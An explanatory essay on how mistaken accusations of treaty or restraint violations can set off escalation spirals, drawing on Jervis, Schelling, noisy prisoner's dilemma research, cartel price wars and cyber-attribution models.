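# Escalation spirals triggered by misattributed violations

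## How a mistaken accusation can set off escalation

An escalation spiral is a sequence in which each side's response to the other provokes a further response. Many spirals grow out of a real grievance, but some begin when a state mistakenly blames a rival for something and punishes it, and the rival hits back. The damage is worst when the two had been in a restraint regime, an arrangement in which each side holds back from something dangerous on condition that the other does too. A restraint regime can be a treaty, such as a ban on nuclear tests, or an unwritten habit, such as leaving each other's ships alone. There are now proposals to restrain secret projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An act that breaks the restraint is a violation, and misattribution means blaming a party for a violation it did not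 commit.

Restraint regimes usually need some form of punishment, since a party that could cheat for free might well do so. But punishment requires a judgment about who did what, often in a hurry and on partial evidence, and the judgment can be wrong. From there the trouble runs through six steps:

1. Something ambiguous happens: a radar echo, a tremor, an explosion, an informant's report.
2. One party accuses another of a violation.
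3. The accuser retaliates, doing harm to the accused in answer to the supposed violation.
4. The accused, knowing that it did nothing, reads the harm as unprovoked aggression.
5. The accused counter-retaliates against what it takes to be an attack.
6. The accuser treats the new blow as proof of the old charge, and the restraint ends although nobody had broken it.

This sequence can unfold even if neither government is reckless. At step four, the accuser does not know that the accused is innocent, and the accused often does not know that the accuser sincerely believes the charge. Each government can then sincerely tell its public that the other struck first, and a tit-for-tat policy of answering every strike with another gives neither a reason to stop. Either side can interrupt the escalation along the way. The accuser can wait for better evidence or complain without striking, and the accused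 can guess that the accusation is a mistake and say so before it retaliates.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose one country's agents sabotage a power station in another, and the victim punishes a third country that wasn't involved. The country responsible may have intended this. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) points to work by Arthur Lee Burns on "catalytic" war, in which a mischievous outsider provokes two others into fighting by an act that could be blamed on more than one party.

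In other cases there is no violation. An earthquake looks like a bomb test, or a seagull on radar looks like a bomber. Such an alarm is called a false positive, and a violation that raises no alarm is called a false negative.

Mistaking an accident for an attack is different from accusing the wrong party, because the accused did cause the event. A pilot strays over a border, or a crew fires a missile by mistake, and the victim assumes that the other side's leaders ordered it.

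The accused needs a different defence in each case. If someone else committed the violation, the accused has to show who did it, or at least that it could not have done it itself. If nothing happened, it has to prove a negative, which generally requires verification through inspection, monitoring or data exchange, so that a rival can check for itself. If the violation was an accident, the accused has to admit the act and then persuade an angry rival that it was unintentional, which may be the hardest defence of all. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) writes in *War and Misperception* that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards, with every relevant record open.

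### How often an alarm is right

Good monitoring does not by itself protect against false charges. Take some illustrative numbers, which describe no real regime. In a given year 2% of rivals cheat. Monitoring catches 80% of the cheats, and 5% of the innocent raise an alarm anyway. Out of 1,000 rivals, 20 cheat and 16 of those set off an alarm. Of the 980 that do not cheat, 49 set one off too. That makes 65 alarms, of which 16 are right, or about 25%. As a formula:

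P(cheat | alarm) = (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 0.25

A government that punished on every alarm would punish an innocent party three times out of four, with a system that most officials would describe as fairly accurate. The reason is that cheats are so rare that even a small error rate among the many innocents swamps them. Changing one number at a time gives an idea of what matters:

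| Rivals that cheat | Cheats caught | Innocents that raise an alarm | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| 2% | 100% | 5% | 29% |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 62% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% makes an alarm much more likely to be correct, while catching every cheat barely helps. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance that the rival really cheated rises to about 84%. The systems must be independent because two agencies reading the same intercepted message amount to roughly one alarm. Watching more rivals also makes a false alarm more likely. With ten innocent rivals, the chance that at least one sets off an alarm within the year is about 40%.

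An alarm raises the estimated probability of a violation from 2% to 25%, which is ample reason to investigate but a poor basis for harming someone. A year without an alarm lowers the estimate to under half a percent.

### How the accused reads the punishment

The table's last row means that two governments can see the same alarm from the same instrument, and one will put the probability of guilt at 25% while the other puts it at 80%, only because the second began with a lower opinion of its rivals. Jervis's best-known contribution to the subject concerns this kind of disagreement and contrasts two models of how conflicts grow.

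In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility even though their differences could be resolved. One punishes the other, expecting it to behave better, but the other becomes angry or frightened and acts more aggressively. The first state concludes that the punishment was too mild and punishes harder, and the cycle repeats. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates the resolve of states that are content with the status quo. It takes a concession as a sign of weakness, demands more, ignores the warnings that eventually follow and goes too far. Jervis associates the spiral model with World War I and the deterrence model with World War II, but warns that neither war fits its model very well.

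The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* says that conciliation is safer than threats if the spiral model holds, but that peace depends on firmness if the deterrence model holds. A rival that denies a violation, is punished for it and starts building up its forces could fit either model. It may be innocent and frightened, in which case more pressure will make matters worse, or it may have cheated and want to find out whether its accuser will back down, in which case easing off would be a mistake. The build-up alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. This is why Jervis regards the disagreement between the two camps as less about theory than about what the other state wants.

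An accuser tends to mistake hostility that it provoked for unprovoked malice. According to the handout, governments underrate how aggressive their own conduct is, attribute it to circumstances that the other side created, and assume that the other side knows this. Jervis gives an example from the Korean War. As American troops moved towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene to defend itself because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed that it had had no cause for alarm, so they could explain the intervention only by unremitting Chinese hostility. India had understood China's point of view in 1950, but when China attacked India in 1962, Indian leaders saw the attack as unprovoked and gave up on cooperation. Jervis thinks that states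 overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, though he allows that there are many exceptions.

The accused government has its own reasons to overreact. Jervis draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people avoid gambles over gains but take them over losses. Most people prefer a sure $10 to a 20% chance of $55. Offered a sure loss of $10 or a 20% chance of losing $55, most gamble, although on average the gamble costs them a dollar more. Because people measure a loss against where they stood shortly before, a leader who has just suffered a setback may take unusual risks to undo it. A wrongly punished government is in that position. Its accuser expects it to accept the punishment and move on, because the accuser thinks the punishment is fair and limited.

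The handout also suggests that threats are safest when the other state is an aggressor and knows it. A wrongly accused state knows it is innocent of this charge, whatever else it may be planning, so it is not hiding the alleged violation and a show of firmness cannot expose it. It may well conclude that compliance brings no benefit, since it was already complying.

Because nobody can remove the uncertainty, Jervis advises choosing policies that will not fail disastrously if the assumption behind them is wrong. A state would combine firmness and credible threats with reassurance and a real willingness to consider the other side's interests. He admits that neither decision-makers nor academics have fully worked out how to do this.

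### When fear is enough

In some situations, the accused may attack without waiting to be hit first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational parties who both prefer peace could still convince themselves to attack. He described a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

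In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which contains the same analysis, he gives the problem numbers. The first figure in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Both states do best if both hold back. A state that expects restraint should hold back, because its payoff is 1 if it does and 0.5 if it attacks. A state that expects an attack should attack too, because 0 is better than −0.5. If A assigns probability p to an attack by B, its expected payoff is 1 − 1.5p from holding back and 0.5 − 0.5p from attacking, so attacking is better only when p exceeds 50%. At p = 10%, holding back is worth 0.85 and attacking 0.45. If a false report raises p to 60%, attacking is worth 0.2 and holding back only 0.1, even though B's plans have not changed.

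This is crisis instability. Each side gains by striking first if it expects the other to strike, so fear alone can start a war. Its severity depends on what a surprise attack achieves. If a lone attacker gets h and its victim −h, the threshold for striking first is 1 − h. When h is 0.1, even a successful first strike leaves the attacker little better off than a mutual war would, so a state would have to be 90% sure that an attack was coming before it struck. Nuclear weapons that survive a first strike push the threshold up towards this level. Jervis adds that the command systems are more vulnerable than the weapons themselves, which restores some of the advantage of striking first.

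The probabilities from the base-rate calculation can be used in the same table. Suppose the suspected violation is preparation for an attack, and one alarm puts its probability at 25%. Holding back is still the better choice, worth about 0.63 against 0.38 for striking. A second independent alarm raises the probability to 84%, which makes striking the better choice. A government that mistakes a repeat of the first alarm for a second independent one will therefore strike when it should have waited.

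Schelling's result is more reassuring than the burglar story suggests. He supposed that each side has some probability of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and asked whether the two sides' fears would feed on each other. If both sides calculate rationally, they do not. With a probability of 0.2 on each side, both still choose restraint, though peace is worth less to them (0.64 instead of 1). With 0.8 on each side, both attack at once. There is no gradual build-up, because either one side's basic probability is high enough to justify an attack, or fear of the other side's fear gives neither a reason to attack. But the result depends on both sides knowing these probabilities. Misattribution removes that condition, because the accuser now has a wrong estimate of how likely the accused is to attack, and the accused may not know what that estimate is.

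When Schelling adds a warning system, the build-up returns even for rational players. For a given budget, a system that misses fewer real attacks will raise more false alarms. A state that feels more threatened will sensibly demand less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival sees that danger and lowers its own standard of evidence in turn. The 5% false-alarm rate in the earlier example can therefore change. If a nervous government retunes its monitoring to catch 95% of cheats and its false-alarm rate rises to 20%, only about 9% of its alarms will be right, unless its rivals have become more likely to cheat. Both sides would gain by agreeing to demand more evidence before responding, but neither can observe how much the other will require when an alarm sounds. Schelling suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning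 system.

In January 1995, a false alarm led Russia to take the first steps toward escalation. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. According to the US European Command, the rocket's path included an air corridor that runs from American missile silos in North Dakota to Moscow, and Russia put nuclear forces on alert. Russia had received notice of the launch, but NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* recounts that the message never went up the chain of command. President Boris Yeltsin received the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike and consulted his advisers. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*, they concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It fell into the sea 24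 minutes after launch.

It is unclear how close this came to disaster. The Nuclear Museum quotes the former CIA director James Woolsey, who told Congress in 1996 that there had been some sort of alert but not a full strategic one. In the six-step sequence, the episode stopped between the ambiguous event and the accusation. The better evidence arrived within minutes, and relations were good enough that a surprise American attack seemed implausible. Chatham House, the London policy institute, compares the case with two scares from 1983, a far tenser year, to show how much the political climate affects such judgments. In one of them, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles when it had detected sunlight on high clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected an error and waited for corroboration, which never came.

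### Do wars ever start by accident?

Many scholars doubt that such spirals lead to war. The Sydney Institute's *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey's *The Causes of War* (1973), quotes his conclusion: "No wars are unintended or 'accidental'." He says leaders often don't intend the war to be as long and bloody as it turns out to be. Jervis reports a dispute between Blainey and the historian Patrice Higonnet over the Seven Years' War. Higonnet held that nobody had wanted the war, and that France and Britain had magnified a trivial quarrel by answering each other's moves. Blainey replied that mastery of North America had been at stake from the beginning, and that the first moves were small because each side thought it could win with little effort.

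The historian Marc Trachtenberg rejects the usual example of an accidental war, 1914, which A. J. P. Taylor described as a "war by timetable" in which mobilisation plans outran diplomacy. In Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis summarises Trachtenberg's two objections. The factual objection is that the continental powers gave astonishingly little thought to what a settlement might look like, so there was no promising negotiation for mobilisation to cut short. The theoretical objection is that the danger of war makes states compromise, so moving closer to war is part of bargaining, and a government that holds out until the last moment has not necessarily lost control. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, replying in the same forum, disagree with Trachtenberg about German responsibility but leave even less room for accident. Copeland thinks that Germany preferred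 a continental war to a local one, and that the much-studied order of the mobilisations is a distraction. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, also finds that modern research points to deliberate choices in 1914, and complains that theorists of deterrence and of spirals still build on the idea of accident.

Schelling's logic ought to lead to pre-emptive wars, which states start because they expect an imminent attack. In a count published in 1995, the political scientist Dan Reiter found three over about a century, according to the Carnegie Council: World War I, China's intervention in Korea, and the Six Day War of 1967. If Copeland is right about Germany, even World War I is a doubtful case. Some sceptics, such as Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about Taiwan, also argue that believing in accidental wars makes governments so tentative that they signal weakness and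 erode deterrence.

Defenders of the idea of inadvertent war reply that sceptics attack a weak version of it. In an inadvertent war, someone still gives the order to fight, but neither side wanted war when the crisis began, and they reached it through misreadings and reactions to them. Jervis, writing on arms control, counts a war as inadvertent if the states could have avoided it without sacrificing their core values, even if every cabinet involved voted for it. He thinks the leaders of 1914 would have preferred concessions had they known what four years of fighting would bring, so in one sense misperception did cause the war. Blainey's remark about length and bloodshed comes close to conceding this.

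Schelling replies that governments act on incomplete evidence and ambiguous warnings, that the people deciding do not share the same values or estimates, and that the outcome may depend on who happens to be in the room. He argues that it is unreasonable to deny in principle that a state could do something irrevocable on a false alarm. In *Inadvertent War*, Scheideler (2013) argues that inadvertent wars are rare but do happen.

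The rarity of such wars is also hard to interpret. Jervis points out that leaders who fear losing control stay further from the brink, so the good record may be partly due to the fear that the sceptics want to dispel. The think tank CNAS (2024) is more hopeful, arguing that truly inadvertent wars are rare because leaders hold back. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the Americans did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down one of their spy planes. On either view, caution helped prevent war, and nobody can assume that leaders will always be cautious. In addition, Reiter's count includes only wars that began in anticipation of an attack, so it would exclude a war that began when a state retaliated for an attack it wrongly believed had already happened.

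The sceptics seem to have the better case on the narrow question, because wars that no government decided on are very hard to find. But the six steps can happen without such a war. The accusation, the retaliation and the counter-retaliation are all decisions, each defensible given what the decider believed. The restraint can also collapse without any war, because the parties may go back to testing, arming or sabotaging.

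Jervis raises a harder objection to his own model, which is that rising hostility can reveal a conflict that was there all along. The United States and Japan traded threats through the 1930s and often misread each other, but correcting the misreadings would not have saved the peace, because Japan would risk defeat to keep its dominance of China and the United States would fight to prevent it. Such cases can be hard to judge. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis says that over the years he has given different answers on whether the Cold War, the conflict he studied most, grew out of each side's search for security. A false accusation can therefore cause a collapse, set off one that was coming anyway, or serve as a pretext that the accuser half knew to be weak. To tell these apart, we have to ask what each side would have done if it had known the truth on the day of the accusation.

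## What happens to reciprocity when signals are wrong

Historians can rarely establish what two governments would have done had they known the truth. A model can settle the matter by assumption: make both parties honest, let one misread the other once, and see what follows. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In a restraint regime, cooperating means holding back and defecting means committing a violation. These are the standard payoffs, with A's first:

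| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects), and the same is true for B. If they play once, both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating. If they play many times, cooperation becomes possible, because a player who defects in one round can expect the other to retaliate in the next.

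Tit for tat, the best-known reciprocal strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code and reran the larger, 63-entry tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns. Most of the rest went to a program by Otto Borufsen that plays much like tit for tat but can escape endless alternating retaliation. That ability was of little use in Axelrod's tournament, where every program saw its opponent's moves correctly.

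### One misread move

Suppose that A and B both play tit for tat and have always cooperated. In round 3, B misreads A's cooperation as a defection.

| Round | A plays | B plays | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | cooperate (B sees a defection) | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 |
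| 7 | defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 |

In round 4, B punishes a violation that never happened. A sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in round 5. But B has gone back to cooperating by then, because A cooperated in round 4, so B also sees an unprovoked defection. They take turns defecting forever and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, though neither is angry or afraid and each defects only in response to a real or mistakenly perceived defection.

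Another misreading can end the quarrel or make it worse. If A mistakes B's defection in round 6 for cooperation, both cooperate from round 7 on. If B instead mistakes A's cooperation in round 6 for a defection, both defect from round 7 on, earning 1 point each per round.

When two players use tit-for-tat, each move copies the other player's last move, forming two independent chains of copies that go back to the first round. If each copy has a small chance of being wrong, the first moves eventually stop affecting play, and any given move is as likely to be a defection as not. The four cells of the payoff table then come up equally often, so the long-run average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose by tossing coins. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, give the same formula.

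The error rate does not appear in the formula, so rates of 1% and 5% lead to the same long-run value of 2.25. The rate affects only how soon the players get there. At 1%, a quarter of all moves are defections after about 34 rounds, and at 5% after about seven. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that tit for tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Better monitoring therefore delays the decline between two tit-for-tat players, but only perfect monitoring prevents it.

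### Forgiving one defection in three

Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity to tit-for-tat. A generous player always answers cooperation with cooperation, but lets an apparent defection pass with probability q. If q is too low, retaliation after an error can continue for a long time, but if q is too high, a rival can cheat and expect to get away with it.

The upper limit follows from the payoffs. A patient rival that cheats once gains 5 − 3 = 2. In the next round, when it has gone back to cooperating, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the rival gets 0 instead of 3. Its expected loss is 3(1 − q), so cheating does not pay as long as

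2 ≤ 3(1 − q), or q ≤ 1/3.

A rival could also cheat in every round. It would get 5 whenever the generous player forgave it and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q, which beats 3 only if q is above 1/2. The limit set by occasional cheating is lower, so a player can forgive at most one apparent defection in three. Grim (1996) lists this version of the rule and a stricter one, under which a player forgives one in ten.

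After a misreading, B strikes with probability 2/3, A strikes back with probability 2/3, and so on. The mistake leads to two blows on average before cooperation resumes. The chance of five or more blows is about 13%.

The limit of one third assumes that the rival can count on an accurate response. If the generous player misreads a fraction e of moves, in either direction, cheating makes less difference to what the rival suffers, and the most a player can afford to forgive falls to 1 − 2/(3 − 5e). Working this through for several error rates gives:

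| Moves misread | Most that a player can forgive | Long-run average with that forgiveness | Long-run average with tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 32% | 2.98 | 2.25 |
| 5% | 27% | 2.88 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 20% | 2.73 | 2.25 |
| 20% | 0% | 2.25 | 2.25 |

At low error rates, forgiveness recovers nearly everything that tit for tat loses. As errors become more common, honest players need forgiveness more, but players can forgive less without making violations profitable. Above a 20% error rate, even a player that never forgives cannot make an occasional violation unprofitable.

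### Contrition, and why the accused may not manage it

A contrite tit-for-tat player accepts punishment for its own mistakes. If A defects by accident, B retaliates for one round while A continues to cooperate, and then both cooperate again. Cheats cannot exploit this contrition, because the contrite player still punishes every defection that it did not provoke.

A third approach, Pavlov or win-stay, lose-shift, is to repeat a move that earned 5 or 3 and change one that earned 1 or 0. After an error, two Pavlov players both defect for one round, earn 1 each and return to cooperation together. However, Pavlov cooperates every other round with a rival that never cooperates. In a mathematical analysis of evolving populations, Imhof and colleagues proved that Pavlov took over if the benefit of cooperation was more than twice its cost, and that permanent defection took over otherwise. Tit for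 tat never took over, but its presence made it easier for cooperation to start.

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) added generous, contrite and Pavlov players to the programs from Axelrod's second tournament and gave every choice a 1% chance of being reversed. Pavlov was not robust. Generosity did very well against programs that had not adapted to noise. Contrition did better still among players that had, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

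Their errors, though, were slips in carrying out a choice, and a player knows when it has slipped. In a misreading, the error is in the accuser's perception of the other player's move. If both players in the table of rounds 2 to 7 were contrite, every move would stay the same. As far as A knows, it has done nothing wrong, so it treats B's blow in round 4 as unprovoked and retaliates. B believes its blow was a just punishment, so it has nothing to be contrite about either, and it treats A's retaliation as a new offence.

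Contrition can thus help when a pilot strays over a border and his government finds out, but not when a government learns of the alleged violation only from the punishment or knows the charge is false. An innocent government could still tolerate a punishment it did not deserve. Such generosity works even when no one knows whose mistake it was, but it has to overcome the reasons for anger and risk-taking that Jervis describes.

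### What people do in the laboratory

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) examined whether people forgive in this way. In the experiment, 384 people at Harvard played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, a game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so they couldn't be sure whether a partner's defection was deliberate or accidental. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

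With the most generous payoff, where the benefit was four times the cost, the researchers also ran games with fewer errors and with none:

| | No errors | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative moves overall | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

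Errors made people more patient. Many said afterwards that they had attributed a partner's first defection to chance. Few played tit for tat (the researchers estimate about 7% when the computer reversed one move in eight), and nobody seems to have played Pavlov. Lenient rules, such as waiting for two defections in a row before retaliating, were more common. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones where the payoffs made cooperation sustainable. Cooperation fell to 32% where the benefit was only one and a half times the cost, so that permanent defection was the only equilibrium.

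Patient players can be exploited, because a partner who defects every other round never defects twice in a row and so never triggers the two-defection rule. Even with the most generous payoff, 23% of the players in the one-in-eight treatment appear to have always defected. FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the experiment, which succeeded.

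These players knew exactly how often the computer interfered. A government that receives an intelligence report usually doesn't know how often such reports are wrong, and its officials may believe that this one cannot be. If so, the government is more like the players in the error-free games, who forgave least. It also has more at stake than the subjects, who took home $22 on average. But a government can investigate or ask its rival for an explanation, which the subjects could not do.

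### When each answer is larger than the last

A player using tit for tat returns exactly what they receive, so feuds neither grow nor fade. People find it hard to match what they receive this exactly. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of volunteers press on each other's fingers. A motor first pressed on one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns, each told to press as hard as the other just had. Neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn, and went up by 3.2 newtons over eight turns.

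A follow-up with 12 other people explained why. When they tried to reproduce a force by pressing on their own finger, they pressed too hard, because the brain anticipates the result of its own movement and damps the sensation by about half. They were far more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. Two children can therefore both be telling the truth when each complains that the other hit harder. This physical mechanism does not apply to governments, which act at a distance, as the joystick users did. A government that retaliates too hard must have some other reason, such as the tendency to underrate its own aggressiveness described in the spiral model.

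If each retaliation is r times as large as the blow before it, the nth retaliation is rⁿ times as large as the first blow. With r = 1.38, the eighth retaliation is about 13 times as large as the first blow. With r = 0.8, it is about a sixth as large, and the sum of all the blows never exceeds five times the first, however long the exchange lasts.

Suppose one side returns r times the force it receives and the other returns s times. Each full cycle multiplies the force by r × s, so the spiral grows if r × s is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. One restrained side can therefore stop a spiral even if the other overreacts. If its rival returns 138% of the force it receives, the restrained side has to return less than about 72%. Forgiveness has a similar effect. A player that answers two blows in three, each time 38% too hard, returns 92% of the force on average, which is just low enough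 for the expected force to shrink.

The accuser can reduce every later retaliation proportionally by making the first punishment smaller, but only the rate of response determines whether the retaliations grow.

### Price wars among honest firms

A restraint regime may not be able to do without wrongful punishment, even though in all these games it would be better if nobody retaliated for an error. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) shows why, using a model of a cartel.

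The firms in a cartel have agreed to limit output to keep the price high, but each would gain by secretly producing more. Each firm can see the market price but not the others' output, and the price may drop either because someone has cheated or because demand is weak. The firms follow a rule that if the price falls below a trigger level, they all produce at the ordinary competitive rate for a set number of periods and then return to the agreed limits.

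If the trigger and the length of the price war are chosen well, no firm cheats, because cheating makes a war more likely. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. Strangely, when the price falls, every firm in the model can work out that nobody has cheated and that weak demand is to blame, yet they fight the price war anyway. If they agreed to overlook a low price whenever nobody had cheated, a firm could cheat and blame weak demand, so restraint would no longer be in its interest.

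The model had a historical counterpart in the Joint Executive Committee, an American railway cartel that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. The members agreed on how to share the traffic, but each set its own rates, and a railway that carried less than its share could not easily tell whether a rival had secretly cut its price or the week had just been bad. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, examined 328 weeks of records from 1880 to 1886 and found that the cartel had switched back and forth between cooperation and price wars. Other things being equal, the price was about 66% higher in the cooperative weeks and the quantity shipped was about a third lower.

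Glenn Ellison (1994) reexamined the same records in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*. He tested Green and Porter's explanation against a rival theory, in which firms are most tempted to undercut each other during booms, and the evidence favoured Green and Porter. He estimated that the railways charged close to the monopoly price in their cooperative weeks, which is more collusion than Porter had found. He also considered whether some members really had cut prices in secret. If they had, part of the punishment was deserved. The railways are therefore good evidence that restraint can break down and recover many times, but weaker evidence that no member had cheated.

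These price wars did not turn into an escalation spiral because, at least in the model, the punishment falls on every firm alike, has a fixed end, and follows a rule that all the firms understood beforehand. A firm that suffers in a price war has no reason to think it was singled out, so it has nothing to avenge. But a state that bombs or sabotages a suspected violator does single it out, and the target may not know when the attacks will stop.

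### The compliance condition

The cartel's problem can be put as a general condition. A party that cheats collects some gain, and suffers the penalty with whatever probability the guilty do. A party that complies suffers the same penalty with the probability that applies to the innocent. Complying is the better choice if

gain from cheating < penalty × (chance of punishment if guilty − chance of punishment if innocent).

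If a guilty party suffers a penalty of 10 80% of the time and an innocent one suffers it 5% of the time, cheating raises the expected penalty by 10 × 0.75 = 7.5, so cheating for a smaller gain isn't worthwhile. If the chance of punishing an innocent party rises to 40%, that increase falls to 10 × 0.40 = 4. A party that stood to gain 5 would have complied before but will now cheat, even though its chance of being punished for cheating is still 80%, because the expected penalty for complying has risen from 0.5 to 4.

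Wrongful punishment therefore weakens deterrence as well as being unfair. The accuser can try to compensate with a heavier penalty, but deterring gains of up to 7.5 again would require a penalty of 18.75, and an innocent party's expected loss would then be 7.5, compared with 0.5 in the original case. Forgiveness also weakens deterrence. In the original case, leaving one alarm in three unpunished reduces the largest gain deterred from 7.5 to 5.

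This condition is in tension with the base-rate calculation, in which three out of four alarms were false. With the same 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, punishing every alarm strongly deters cheating, even though most of those punished are innocent. The share of innocents among the punished rises as deterrence improves, because fewer parties cheat, and it reaches 100% in Green and Porter's cartel. So a government may have a coherent reason to punish on evidence that is probably wrong.

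But the condition ignores retaliation, and the case for punishing on weak evidence depends on innocent parties not retaliating. Suppose that an innocent party does, and that each side responds with four-fifths of the harm it has just received. A penalty of 10 then brings retaliation of 8, a response of 6.4 and so on. By the end, the accused has lost about 28 and the accuser about 22, so an accuser that expected to lose little by punishing has made a bad mistake. If the responses grow instead of shrinking, the losses have no upper limit.

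### When the accuser must also work out who did it

The condition so far holds the accuser's behaviour fixed. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) lets the accuser decide after seeing the evidence. Its main application is cyberattacks. Several potential attackers face one defender, who is the accuser, and at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal and chooses whom to hit, if anyone. The signal may be a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong attacker. The defender gains from hitting the guilty party and loses from hitting an innocent one.

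An attacker in this model strikes if the benefit exceeds the amount by which striking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. This is the compliance condition with the penalty set to 1. But the defender cares about hitting the right party, so its willingness to retaliate depends on how much it trusts the signal. Reducing false alarms therefore helps both by widening the gap between the guilty and innocent parties' chances of suffering retaliation and by making the defender more willing to retaliate when an alarm sounds.

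If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack more safely. They may also impersonate another attacker. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that the parties most worth impersonating are those that are aggressive and those whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. A state with a bad record therefore attracts false accusations, and the accuser may be reasoning soundly from what it knows.

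In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, intruders broke into Defense Department computers by way of Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, better intelligence can lead to more attacks. In an example with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the potential attackers, Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but the attacks it does detect are clear enough to act on. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then becomes able to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure who is behind an apparently Saudi attack,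 so it stops retaliating against them, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes Iran less sure about apparently Israeli attacks as well. In the end, Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

Greater certainty about who carried out some attacks can also do harm. Suppose American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but can detect it in only some of their attacks. An attack without the code now seems less likely to have come from North Korea, so the United States is less willing to respond to it. In the numerical version of this example, the probability of an attack rises from a quarter to a third.

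The defender does best by committing to a policy in advance. In one example, a single attacker can trigger either a weak signal or a strong one. If the defender decides case by case, it retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker takes every opportunity to attack. If the defender commits in advance, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one, and the attacker takes only a quarter of its opportunities. Once deterrence is working, most weak signals are false alarms, so the defender does best to ignore them. This policy is more discriminating than forgiving one offence in three at random, because it bases forgiveness on the strength of the evidence.

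The model leaves out the second half of the six-step sequence. The game ends after the defender retaliates, so a party that suffers retaliation loses a point and cannot respond, whether or not it was guilty. Two findings might not hold if innocent parties could hit back. One is that a defender gains from committing itself to tougher retaliation after at least some signals, and the other is that a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence.

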